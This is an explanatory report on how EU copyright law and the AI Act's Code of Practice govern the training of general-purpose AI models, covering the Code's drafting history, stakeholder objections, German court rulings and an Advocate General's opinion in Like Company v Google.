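# Copyright compliance by AI developers in the EU: the AI Act's Code of Practice or national copyright law?

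## How copyright law and the AI Act each govern AI training

Developers train large AI models on enormous collections of text, images, audio and code, much of it copied from the web and under copyright. In the European Union, two bodies of law apply to that copying. Copyright law, which EU directives have partly harmonised, gives authors and publishers rights that they enforce themselves in national courts. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, adds duties for providers, the companies that develop general-purpose AI models and place them on the EU market. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can do many kinds of task and be built into many products. Its provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training content. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises both duties.

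A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how providers can meet their duties under the AI Act, and one of its three chapters concerns copyright. Technology companies and some lawyers have argued that this chapter goes beyond the Act's requirements, while rightsholders (authors, performers, publishers, producers and others who own copyright or related rights) have argued that it falls far short of them. Both complaints depend on what copyright law and the AI Act each require and who may enforce them.

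### Copyright law: private claims in national courts

A directive binds member states, and each state writes it into its own statutes. A court in Munich or Budapest therefore applies German or Hungarian copyright law, interpreting it in light of the directive. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter*, Alexander Peukert and Céline Castets-Renard name the directives that matter most for AI training. A 2001 directive contains the reproduction right, the right to authorise or prohibit copying. A 2004 directive lists the remedies that courts must offer, and the 2019 Copyright Directive contains the exception that AI developers rely on.

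Nobody may copy a protected work without the rightsholder's prior permission unless an exception applies. The exception at issue here is Article 4 of the 2019 directive, which covers text and data mining. The directive, as quoted in CMS's *The AI Act and IP rights*, defines text and data mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. Article 4 requires member states to permit reproductions and extractions (taking material out of a protected database) for that purpose, on two conditions.

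- The person copying must have lawful access to the work. An article that anyone can read on the open web meets this condition, and so does one behind a subscription that the company has paid for. An article obtained by breaking through a paywall does not.
- The rightsholder must not have opted out. Article 4(3) withdraws the exception where the rightsholder has expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner", and for content online it gives machine-readable means as the example.

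A company may keep its copies for as long as it needs them for text and data mining. Article 4 is open to commercial users, whereas Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions and does not let rightsholders opt out. Lawyers still dispute whether the Article 4 exception covers training generative AI.

When a national court is unsure how to interpret a directive, it can pause the case and put questions to the EU Court of Justice. The Budapest Regional Court did so in *Like Company v Google*, a dispute over the Gemini chatbot's use of news articles. Advocate General Szpunar, an adviser to the Court, delivered an opinion on 3 November (Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). The opinion does not bind the judges, and the Budapest court will still have to decide the claim whatever they answer.

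### The AI Act: two duties and one supervisor

The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state without a national statute. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires each provider to adopt a policy for complying with EU law on copyright and related rights (Article 53(1)(c), the copyright-policy duty). In particular, the policy must serve to identify and comply with opt-outs made under Article 4(3) of the Copyright Directive, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". Article 53(1)(d) also requires each provider to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training, using a template from the AI Office. Providers that release their models openly, with public weights, are exempt from some other duties in Article 53 unless the model presents systemic risk, but they must still meet these two.

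Point (c) requires providers to have a policy, but it leaves open how far the AI Office may examine the training data itself. Under *Recital 108*, the Office should monitor whether providers have fulfilled their duties "without verifying or proceeding to a work-by-work assessment of the training data" for copyright compliance. (A recital is an explanatory paragraph before the articles of an EU law; it guides interpretation but creates no duty of its own.) The recital adds that the Act does not affect the enforcement of copyright rules. So an official can ask how a provider's crawler detects opt-outs and whether the method works, but should not determine whether the provider copied a particular novel lawfully. On a natural reading, the Office may still treat a run of missed opt-outs as evidence that a provider has not put its policy into practice.

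### What signing the Code does

Article 56 of the Act gives the AI Office the task of encouraging and facilitating codes of practice, not legislating them. The Office may invite providers and national authorities to help draw them up, and civil society, industry, academia and independent experts may support the work. Peukert co-chaired the Code's copyright working group, and Castets-Renard was its vice-chair.

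A provider that signs the Code may rely on it to demonstrate compliance with Article 53 until a harmonised European standard appears. A provider that does not sign must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. Signing therefore spares a company the work of devising and defending its own method. It can also help a company facing a fine, because the Commission must take Code commitments into account when it sets the amount.

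Signing the Code does not protect a provider from enforcement by the Commission. A harmonised standard would create a presumption of conformity, meaning the authorities would start by assuming that the provider complies. The Code creates no such presumption, and by its own terms, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. Adherence carries even less weight under copyright law. Peukert and Castets-Renard warn in their chapter that it "does not constitute compliance with Union law on copyright and related rights". Signatories must check their measures against each member state's copyright statute before they copy anything there, or risk liability.

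A 2026 amendment limited the legal force the Code could gain. Under the original Article 56, which ai-act-law.eu still displays, the Commission could approve a code by implementing act and give it "a general validity within the Union". The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) removed that power on the grounds that codes have "limited legal effect" and so hardly need formal approval. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the obligations in the Act, taking utmost account of the opinion of a board of member-state representatives, and publishes the result. Article 53(4) still refers to an "approved" code, although the approval procedure no longer exists. To address this, a recital in the amending law states that providers should be able to rely on codes the Commission has assessed as adequate.

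### Dates and fines

The duties in Article 53 have applied since 2 August 2025. However, the Commission could investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines only from 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Providers of models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The Digital Omnibus did not change the timetable or the maximum fine for general-purpose models. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the enforcement powers began, and became known mainly for postponing the rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

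The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Fines can be imposed for breaching the Act's substantive duties, failing to answer an information request, giving a misleading answer, refusing access to a model for evaluation, or disregarding a corrective measure. The provider sees the preliminary findings and can reply before any decision. It can then challenge the fine at the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

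The AI Office began to use its powers quickly. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026. He inferred from them that the Office expects providers either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its chapters in another way. The Office may address copyright later, however. Borak (2026) reported in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* that it was expected to take up priority issues such as safety and security first.

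### The five measures of the copyright chapter

Under Measure 1.1, a signatory commits to drawing up a copyright policy, in a single document, for every general-purpose model it places on the EU market. It must keep the policy current, carry it out, and assign responsibility for it inside the company. The Code encourages signatories to publish a summary of the policy but does not require it.

Measure 1.2 covers lawful access by web crawlers, programs that automatically visit and copy web pages. Signatories may not circumvent effective technical protections, including paywalls and subscription barriers. They must also keep their crawlers away from websites that courts or public authorities in the EU or the wider European Economic Area recognise as infringing copyright persistently, repeatedly and on a commercial scale. An EU website is to link to the relevant lists. A pirate library that no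 court or authority has yet recognised in this way falls outside this commitment, though copyright law still applies to anything taken from it.

Measure 1.3 covers opt-outs. Signatories commit to using crawlers that read and follow robots.txt, a plain text file that a website's owner places at the root of the site. Each entry in the file names a crawler (or all of them) and lists the parts of the site that it should not visit. The file does not block access, so it works only if crawlers are built to follow it. The Code refers to the version of the protocol that the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, published as RFC 9309, and to workable later versions.

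Robots.txt applies to a location, so it does not protect a photograph or an article that someone else has reposted on another site. The measure therefore extends to other machine-readable signals, including "asset-based" metadata that travels with the file. It covers these signals only if an international or European standards body has adopted them, or if they are state of the art, technically implementable, widely adopted by rightsholders, and generally agreed in discussions held at EU level.

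The measure leaves rightsholders free to opt out by any other appropriate means, so a reservation can be legally valid even where the Code does not commit signatories to detect it. It also leaves copyright law in force for material that third parties scraped and the provider acquired. Signatories must publish information about their crawlers and let rightsholders receive automatic notice of changes. Those that also run a search engine are only encouraged to try to ensure that opting out of training does not directly harm a site's place in the search index.

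Under Measure 1.4, signatories commit to "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards against outputs that infringe copyright by reproducing protected training content. They must also prohibit infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, alert users to that prohibition in the documentation. The measure applies whether the provider uses the model in its own product or supplies it to another company.

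Under Measure 1.5, each signatory names an electronic point of contact for rightsholders and sets up a procedure for complaints that it has broken its commitments under the chapter. Complaints must be precise and substantiated. The signatory must handle them diligently and within a reasonable time, unless they are manifestly unfounded or repeat a complaint from the same rightsholder that it has already answered. There is no fixed deadline, and complaints are not decided by an outside body.

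### A news site opts out

Suppose a German news publisher adds an entry to its robots.txt file that names a provider's crawler and bars it from the whole site. The crawler copies 20,000 articles regardless, onto a server in Frankfurt. The provider trains a general-purpose model on them and sells access to it across the EU. (The server's location keeps the example simple, since a country's copyright law governs only acts done in that country.)

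The publisher can sue in a German court for infringement of the reproduction right. It has to show that it holds the rights in the articles and that the provider copied them. The publisher's server logs are good initial evidence of the copying. EU law also gives press publishers a separate right over the online use of their publications, but this would probably not help against the training because, in Szpunar's view, training a language model is not an online use of a press publication.

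The provider will plead the text-and-data-mining exception. If the articles were free to read, lawful access is hard to contest, so the case depends on whether the publisher's robots.txt opt-out is an express reservation made in an appropriate manner. The Code's reliance on robots.txt gives the publisher a useful argument, but the judge must decide under the German statute and the directive. If the opt-out is valid, the exception does not apply and the copying was unlawful. The court can then order the provider to stop and to disclose information about the infringement. It can also award damages if the provider knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that it was infringing.

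On the same facts, the AI Office would examine the provider's copyright policy. It can demand a copy and ask how the crawler handles robots.txt. If the provider has signed the Code of Practice, the Office can compare its conduct with Measure 1.3; otherwise it can examine whatever alternative the provider offers. The Office can require a correction, and the Commission can fine the provider if it finds intent or negligence. The Office cannot award the publisher compensation or declare that copying the 20,000 articles infringed copyright.

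The publisher also doesn't control whether any of this happens. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, anyone may use the AI Office's Complaint Tool to report providers of the AI systems the Office supervises. But the copyright-policy duty applies to models rather than systems, so the tool is poorly suited to complaints about training. Mätzler mentions a separate reporting channel for downstream providers, but these are companies that build products on someone else's model, and a newspaper usually isn't one. The publisher can still write to the Office or complain to a signatory under Measure 1.5, but only a lawsuit obliges anyone to rule on its claim.

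The two routes can also reach different results without contradiction. If a software fault made a generally reliable crawler miss this one file, the court could still find infringement, while the Office might reasonably conclude that the provider has an adequate policy and is carrying it out. Conversely, a provider with no policy breaches Article 53 even if every text it copied was out of copyright and no rightsholder has grounds to sue. If the provider had used the articles only for an internal prototype, the publisher could still sue over the copies in Frankfurt, but the provider would owe no duty under Article 53. CMS points out that the Act's definition excludes models used solely for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

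## Whether the Code goes beyond the Act or falls short of it

Peukert and Castets-Renard produced three drafts of the copyright chapter before the final version. Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dates them to 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline. Technology companies and rightsholders often attacked the same clauses for opposite reasons.

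### What changed from draft to draft

Most of the objections concerned six commitments.

| Commitment | First and second drafts | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets obtained from others | Due diligence before signing a contract; later, reasonable efforts to obtain assurances | Reasonable efforts to learn whether the crawler behind the data followed robots.txt | No commitment |
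| Publication of the policy | Public information about the policy | Encouragement to publish a summary | Encouragement to publish a summary |
| Piracy sites | Encouragement to avoid sites on a Commission watch list; later, exclusion of "widely known" sites | Reasonable efforts to exclude sites that courts or authorities recognise as pirate sites | Exclusion of recognised sites |
| Opt-outs other than robots.txt | Best efforts | Best efforts | Full commitment, but only for signals that meet certain conditions |
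| Infringing outputs | Promises from business customers; later, best efforts against overfitting | Reasonable efforts against memorisation | Proportionate technical safeguards |
| Complaints | A performance indicator in the second draft | A channel for complaints | A channel, and a commitment to act on complaints |

Providers get much of their training data from datasets that others scraped. Peukert and Castets-Renard (2025), in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, suggested that signatories check the supplier's website or ask the supplier how it had collected the material. Industry disliked such checks from early on. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobby register, complained that the second draft's "unclear due diligence on dataset acquisitions" created a substantial liability risk. Rightsholders thought the same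 checks too lax. In a January 2025 letter to Commissioner Henna Virkkunen, published under *Joint letters*, their associations warned that providers might escape liability "on the back of flimsy warranties" from dataset compilers in countries where EU rules are hard to enforce. The drafters dropped the measure. COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain and users' rights, took part in the copyright working group throughout. According to its *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice*, the chair explained that every category of stakeholder had criticised the measure.

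The final text commits signatories to publish information about their crawlers, which the third draft mentioned only as an example of what a signatory might do. Only the copyright policy can stay private. When the Code was published, COMMUNIA concluded that the final text had dropped all public disclosure commitments, which is too harsh.

The first draft's approach to piracy relied on the Commission's Counterfeit and Piracy Watch List. COMMUNIA's *Our analysis of the 1st draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* (2024) pointed out that the list collects stakeholders' allegations and contains no findings that anyone broke the law. A later draft solved this problem by relying on courts or authorities to identify pirate sites. But the Swedish rights group Rättighetsalliansen objected in *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft* that crawlers could now take material from every pirate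 site that no court or authority had yet named, and court proceedings are slow. The final text drops the words "reasonable efforts" but still depends on official recognition.

COMMUNIA and the rightsholders agreed that robots.txt is a poor way to opt out of AI training. A publisher cannot use it to refuse one type of use, such as AI training, to all crawlers at once. Only the person or company that controls the website can edit the file, and often that is not the rightsholder. It also does little for music and film, which circulate mostly on other companies' platforms. Through all three drafts, the chair answered that robots.txt was the only signal in large-scale use and the only international standard, so only it could justify a full commitment. The drafters finally extended the full commitment to other signals, but a signal that no standards body has adopted qualifies only if it is generally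 agreed in discussions that include AI providers. Providers could therefore keep such a signal outside the Code for years by withholding their agreement.

The clause on outputs changed the most. At first the drafters encouraged signatories to make business customers promise measures against repeated output "identical or recognisably similar to protected works". Model providers and civil society groups replied that Article 53(1)(c) does not cover downstream systems. COMMUNIA added that the clause would lead to filters that block lawful parody and quotation. The second draft instead targeted overfitting, where a model fits its training examples so closely that it may reproduce them. The third draft targeted memorisation, a word the chair later dropped because it has no legal definition. The final version calls for safeguards against reproduction "in an infringing manner", so it does not cover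 output that is merely similar to a protected work.

The commitment on complaints, by contrast, became stronger after the third draft, which required signatories to accept complaints but not to act on them. Rightsholders called this "an empty gesture" in the *Joint statement on the third draft* from STM, a trade association of academic publishers. The drafters responded by adding a commitment to act on complaints, which industry then criticised.

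### The overreach argument

Companies have mostly asserted, rather than argued, that the Code exceeds the Act. Martin Ebers made the legal argument about the third draft in *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025), published on Verfassungsblog. Lawyers at Freshfields had already observed in *EU AI Act unpacked #19* (2024) that the first draft contained "new obligations not included in the AI Act".

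1. Article 53(1)(c) requires a provider to have a copyright policy, and no more than that.
2. A code of practice may detail the duties in the Act but may not add to them.
3. Some of the Code's measures prescribe conduct that neither the Act nor copyright law prescribes.
4. Those measures therefore exceed the Act and the AI Office's competence. Rules of that kind belong in copyright legislation, and their interpretation belongs to the courts.

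Premise 1 reads the duty too narrowly. The Act requires a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and it mentions opt-outs only after the words "in particular". A policy that covered opt-outs and ignored paywalls would miss one of the two conditions of the text-and-data-mining exception. A group of copyright scholars takes this further in the European Copyright Society's *Copyright and Generative AI* (2025), which Séverine Dusollier, Martin Kretschmer, Thomas Margoni, Péter Mezei, João Pedro Quintais and Ole-Andreas Rognstad drafted. They argue that a provider must keep its policy up to date, carry it out and publish it, and that the policy must let rightsholders opt out effectively. (Peukert belongs to the society but took no part in the opinion.)

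Their weakest argument is that providers must publish their copyright policies. They reason that point (a) of Article 53(1) restricts who may see a provider's technical documentation, while point (c), which covers the copyright policy, contains no such restriction. But point (d) expressly requires providers to publish a summary of their training data, and point (c) does not require them to publish the policy. The Code's choice to only encourage publication therefore looks defensible.

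Whether the Code goes beyond the Act is harder to decide for outputs. COMMUNIA's *2nd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) maintains that Article 53(1)(c) concerns only the copying that goes into a model. The Article's wording contains no such limit, and the reproduction right applies to outputs too. The difficulty is deciding who is responsible for an infringing output. If a provider's own chatbot reproduces a protected song lyric, the provider's copyright compliance policy should cover that. If another company built the chatbot, the infringer may be that company or its user, and Ebers notes that the Copyright Directive does not make one party answer for another's infringement. Measure 1.4 of the Code applies in both situations. The objection that it goes beyond the Act has some force in the second, though less if the model itself contains copies of protected works, which the European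 Copyright Society regards as an open legal question.

Premise 2 has support on both sides of the dispute. COMMUNIA used it against the second draft, saying that the AI Office may help apply the AI Act but may not interpret copyright law. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* replies that the Act sets a minimum for what a code must cover, and that companies have long used EU codes to promise more than the law requires. This works only if nobody enforces the extra promises as duties, so the article proposes a "firewall" between commitments the law requires and those that go further, and a separate code for intellectual property. The final Code has no firewall and presents all five measures together as a way to demonstrate compliance with Article 53(1)(c).

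Whether premise 3 is true depends on the measure. One of Ebers's two copyright examples, the dataset check, is no longer in the Code. CCIA Europe, the Brussels arm of a large technology trade association, named three others in its statement on the final text, *AI Act* (2025): complaint handling, requirements for search engines and vague processes for developing new opt-outs.

- CCIA Europe is right about complaints. Neither the Act nor copyright law obliges a provider to run a complaints procedure for rightsholders.
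- On search engines it is wrong to speak of requirements, because signatories are only encouraged to act. Bruegel's *The European Union is still caught in an AI copyright bind* (2025), from a Brussels economics think tank, makes the same mistake when it writes that the Code "instructs" developers.
- Joining talks about new opt-out signals is voluntary too. The complaint about vagueness is fair, though, since a company cannot tell today which signals it will later have to obey.

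The critics seem to have missed a better example, the Code's rule on robots.txt. Signatories must follow every robots.txt instruction their crawlers find, even when the website's owner holds no rights in the content or only wants to reduce the load on a server. Copyright law requires less, because Article 4(3) of the Copyright Directive gives effect only to reservations by rightsholders. However, the Code does not require any dataset checks.

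So some measures do exceed the Act, but that does not mean anyone exceeded their powers. Ebers's argument about competence concerned formal approval by the Commission through an implementing act, which may "neither amend nor supplement" the law it implements. The 2026 amendment abolished that form of approval, so most of the argument no longer applies to the Code, which companies may decline to sign.

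Barry Scannell and Leo Moore of the law firm William Fry have questioned how voluntary the Code is, as Digital Watch reports in *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*. Freshfields expected the Code to strongly influence how the Commission interprets the Act, whether or not a company signed. According to Chambers, signatories also got a year's grace if they failed to carry out all their commitments. This helped companies that signed in summer 2025 little, because the year ended just as the Commission gained the power to fine anyone. CCIA Europe complained that signatories were worse off than non-signatories, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Code is compulsory in practice.

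Whether the Code goes beyond the Act will depend on how the AI Office treats providers that have not signed it. If the Office rejected such a provider's working copyright policy only because the provider had no complaints procedure, it would be enforcing the Code as if it were law. A provider fined for that reason would have a good argument before the Court of Justice.

### Who signed, and what the companies said

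Meta refused to sign the Code. On 18 July 2025 its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He also endorsed European businesses' warnings that over-reach would hold back AI development in Europe. His statement did not mention copyright, so it is a mistake to cite Meta's refusal as a verdict on the copyright chapter.

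xAI did single out copyright. It signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright provisions "clearly (an) over-reach", in a post that The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) quotes. It did not name a measure or give a legal reason. Google signed everything, but in Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* the company worried that "departures from EU copyright law" could chill the development and deployment of models in Europe. It did not identify the departures either.

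OpenAI was more satisfied with the Code and considered it a workable way to meet the EU's rules, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Bruegel attributes the number of signatures to vague wording, which reassured companies because it left the AI Office plenty of room for interpretation.

The two hold-outs, Meta and xAI, do not appear to have changed their positions in 2026. The European Commission currently lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta is not listed, and xAI is listed only for the safety chapter.

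Of these objections, only CCIA Europe's both addresses the final text and names particular copyright measures. The unsigned lobby paper was also specific, but it addressed the second draft. It asked the drafters to soften opt-outs and dataset checks to "reasonable efforts" and to exclude any effect outside the EU.

### The rightsholders' case

Rightsholders argue that lawmakers wrote Article 53 to help them enforce their rights, and that a code that does not help them do so has failed, even if its legal status is modest.

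In its statement of 28 March 2025, the coalition criticised the third draft almost clause by clause and concluded that "No Code would be better than the fundamentally flawed third draft". It argued that "reasonable efforts" could not satisfy a legal requirement of lawful access, and that the dataset check was too thin to count as due diligence. It also objected that the piracy clause covered "a narrow and incomplete set" of sites, that robots.txt was still the only opt-out signatories had to obey, and that signatories no longer had to disclose whether they complied with opt-outs.

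The Commission replied that the Code was a compromise and that it would look at the final draft before deciding whether to approve it (Meyer, 2025, *Publishers, journalists, and film producers attack 'fundamentally flawed' plan*). In January, officials involved in the drafting had said that the rules had to be abstract because they had to work for sectors from music to text (Kroet, 2025, *Generative AI code contradicts copyright law, industry says*). The need to cover different sectors explains the general wording, but not why a commitment should be weak.

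The final text met some of these objections. Freshfields' *The final general-purpose AI code of practice* notes that firmer commitments replaced "best efforts" throughout the copyright chapter. Forty organisations still rejected the Code on 30 July, along with the Commission's guidelines and its template for the training-data summary. Their *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025), published by IFPI, the record industry's federation, called the claim that the Code struck a fair balance "a betrayal of the EU AI Act's objectives". They asked the Commission to revisit the whole package and enforce Article 53 meaningfully. Unlike the March statement, this one did not identify which of the Code's measures were still too weak.

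The deleted dataset check would have been the best example for those who say the Code falls short of the Act. If a provider downloads a billion web pages from a non-profit whose crawler ignored every opt-out, it breaks neither Measure 1.2 nor Measure 1.3, because these cover only crawlers that the provider runs or has others run on its behalf. The non-profit may owe nothing under the Act either, since the European Copyright Society observes that bodies such as Common Crawl, which scrapes the web, and LAION, which prepares datasets, may not be model providers. The AI Office could still ask how the provider's general policy under Measure 1.1 deals with data from others. It should, because a policy that omits a major source of training data is hardly a policy to comply with copyright law. But the Code does fall short of the Act here, because it gives neither the provider nor the AI Office any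 guidance on what a good answer would be.

### COMMUNIA, and a fear that both sides shared

COMMUNIA agreed with rightsholders about opt-outs and transparency, and with industry about outputs. It wanted signatories to obey every standardised machine-readable opt-out, and said the final text met this demand. It also wanted them to publish the sites they excluded, the crawlers they used and the date from which they had honoured each kind of opt-out, but called the outcome "a missed opportunity". Its proposal went further than the Code by requiring providers to delete opted-out works from their datasets before training a new model. It would not have required them to make existing models "unlearn" those works, which COMMUNIA considered technically infeasible.

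Its account of the second draft also shows that the two camps sometimes had similar concerns. Under that draft, signatories were to make "reasonable and proportionate efforts" to ensure lawful access. Rightsholders said this lowered the protection copyright law gives them, since the directive requires lawful access, not an effort to obtain it. Other participants wondered whether it narrowed the exception, because a company might satisfy the directive by not using illegal means, without checking anything in advance. News Media Europe, which represents news publishers, told Kroet the Code was "backdoor legislation". Ebers, arguing from the opposite side, called it a possible "Trojan horse". Both expected a voluntary text to rewrite, in practice, rules that only lawmakers and judges may change.

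The drafters replaced the general promise with specific ones, such as not circumventing paywalls. In the final chapter, Peukert and Castets-Renard also leave the interpretation of copyright law to the courts, but that disclaimer cannot stop common practices from forming among providers. If every large provider builds its crawlers around robots.txt, publishers will feel pressure to use it whatever the directive allows. The European Copyright Society warned early on against letting one technical solution become mandatory in this way.

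## Whether EU copyright law allows AI training and reaches training abroad

The AI Act requires providers to have a policy to comply with copyright law, and that policy can require no more than copyright law does. What it must require for training depends largely on whether the text-and-data-mining exception covers generative AI. If the exception applies, a provider complies at the training stage by copying only lawfully accessible works and obeying opt-outs. Otherwise, the provider needs a licence for almost every protected work in its dataset, and a Code built around robots.txt helps providers honour opt-outs when the law requires licences. Many of the models that Europeans use come from American companies, and if EU copyright law does not govern copying in the United States, those companies' policies may barely cover training.

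### Training as text and data mining

The definition of text and data mining favours the providers because it begins with "any" and gives patterns and correlations only as examples. Training a language model fits it quite easily. A program predicts the next fragment of text in billions of passages and adjusts the model's numerical weights whenever the prediction is off, so the finished weights record regularities in the text. Article 4 also does not restrict what a company does with the results.

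The AI Act provides another argument that Article 4 covers at least some AI training. Its copyright-policy duty refers to opt-outs, which are only needed where the exception would otherwise apply, so lawmakers in 2024 evidently assumed that it applied to some training. Their assumption does not bind a court interpreting a 2019 directive, but it would be odd for a court to ignore it.

Opponents reply that the directive predates generative AI. Nicola Lucchi made this case in a 2025 study for the European Parliament, *Generative AI and Copyright*, which found a mismatch between the exception and the way developers now use protected works. In a more technical version of the argument, Tim Dornis and Sebastian Stober wrote in 2024 that mining extracts information about works, whereas generative training also absorbs how authors express themselves, which is what copyright protects. The distinction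 is real, but the directive's definition of mining doesn't make it. Because that definition begins with "any", lawmakers' failure to foresee chatbots is also a weak reason to exclude generative training from it.

Opponents have a stronger argument under the three-step test, which the directive applies to Article 4. The test allows an exception only in certain special cases, and only if it does not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably prejudice the rightsholder's legitimate interests. Copying much of the web to build products that compete with the copied works seems unlikely to pass. The usual reply is that a publisher who wants to sell training licences can opt out, which removes the exception and preserves the market for licences, but this holds only to the extent that the opt-out works.

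Some scholars deny that training needs a copyright exception. Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a Google-funded study, argue that training is not reproduction as such, because it encodes statistical patterns and does not fix protected expression. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) argues that training may well involve reproduction. The disagreement matters less than it seems to, because someone has to download the works and store them in a dataset before training starts, and those downloads are copies whichever view is right.

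Project DISCO, a technology industry blog, warns that Europe could lose a €1.2 trillion opportunity if the Court of Justice restricts data mining, and that small companies would find licensing hardest to afford. This economic argument could be a reason to write a broad exception, but it is little evidence of how broad the present one is.

### The German judgments

Two German disputes have tested the exception, at different points between the first download and the finished product.

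The first concerned LAION, a non-profit that prepares datasets. In 2021 it downloaded a picture by the photographer Robert Kneschke from a stock agency's website so that software could check whether the image matched its text description. It then added a link and the description to a dataset of nearly six billion such pairs. The agency's terms of use prohibited automated access. Kneschke sued, and the Hamburg Regional Court dismissed his claim in September 2024 under the exception for scientific research. The Hanseatic Higher Regional Court dismissed his appeal in December 2025 and held that the general exception in Article 4 also covered the download. It allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

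The judgment gives providers some reassurance because it supports the view that preparing a training dataset is text and data mining. But LAION trained no model with the picture, so the judgment does not decide how the law treats later steps.

GEMA v OpenAI addressed those later steps. GEMA, which manages rights for German composers and lyricists, showed that ChatGPT would reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour, though OpenAI could appeal. The court accepted that the exception can cover copies made while assembling a dataset. But it found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics, which created further copies inside the models. It held that the exception did not cover these copies, because storing a song is not a way of analysing it and interferes with the author's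 ability to exploit it. The court also held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers.

The Munich judgment doesn't prohibit training, but it makes lawfulness depend partly on what the finished model retains, which a provider cannot fully know until it has trained the model. A company could respect every opt-out and still infringe because its model memorised a famous chorus that appeared on thousands of websites. If higher courts agree, a copyright policy that deals only with crawlers will be inadequate, and the Code's commitment on outputs will look more necessary.

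### Szpunar's opinion in *Like Company v Google*

The first generative AI case to reach the Court of Justice arose from Gemini's summary of a Hungarian news article. Like Company runs Hungarian web portals funded by advertising. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) says that one of these portals reported in July 2023 that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user later asked Gemini to summarise the article. The summary mentioned a 25-metre pool and critics with environmental concerns, neither of which was in the article.

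Like Company sued over both Gemini's training and its answers. It relied on the press publishers' right and confirmed at the hearing that it claimed no copyright in the articles. This made the case poorly suited to questions about training. The European Copyright Society called the reference "factually murky" and urged the Court to be cautious.

Advocate General Szpunar advised the judges not to answer the two training questions, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles and, in any event, he does not regard training as an online use of a press publication. The second reason would not apply to a novelist or newspaper suing under ordinary copyright, since the reproduction right is not limited to online uses.

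Szpunar then answered the questions anyway, for completeness. In his view, training involves acts of reproduction, but the text-and-data-mining exception generally permits them. He held that the exception must be interpreted in light of its wording, context and purpose. The three-step test did not call for a different interpretation, he found, because the exception is a special case that neither conflicts with normal exploitation nor unreasonably prejudices rightsholders.

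*EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the conditions on this permission. Developers may not scrape manifestly illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries (large unauthorised collections of books and papers), or circumvent technical protections. They must also respect opt-outs. The ban on illegal sources is stricter than the Code's commitment on piracy, which covers a site only if it has been officially recognised as a piracy site.

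Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects to the opinion's economics. He counts 34 premises about the market, 18 of them without a source, and says that no competition authority has confirmed the central premise, that publishers can bargain. This is also a problem for the defence of the exception, because a right to refuse protects the market for licences only if publishers can afford to refuse.

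Most of the opinion's practical advice concerns Gemini's answers. The chatbot retrieves current web pages and uses them to compose its reply, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. The CJEU's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), sets out two ways this can infringe the press publishers' right of reproduction. The chatbot may have accessed the article unlawfully, for instance by getting round a paywall, or its answer may reuse the article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Anyone may still repeat the facts. The provider is responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken suitable measures to counter them credibly and effectively. Rijo reports that the dolphin summary, which was partly invented, does not appear to meet Szpunar's test.

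Both sides can cite the opinion in their favour, and Google immediately did. Its spokesperson told AFP, in *IA* (2026), that Szpunar had recognised that EU law allows training on publicly available information. That statement omits the opt-outs, although Google also mentioned the controls it offers publishers. AFP expected a judgment within about six months of the opinion and noted that the Court usually follows its Advocates General. The Court had not ruled by early December 2026.

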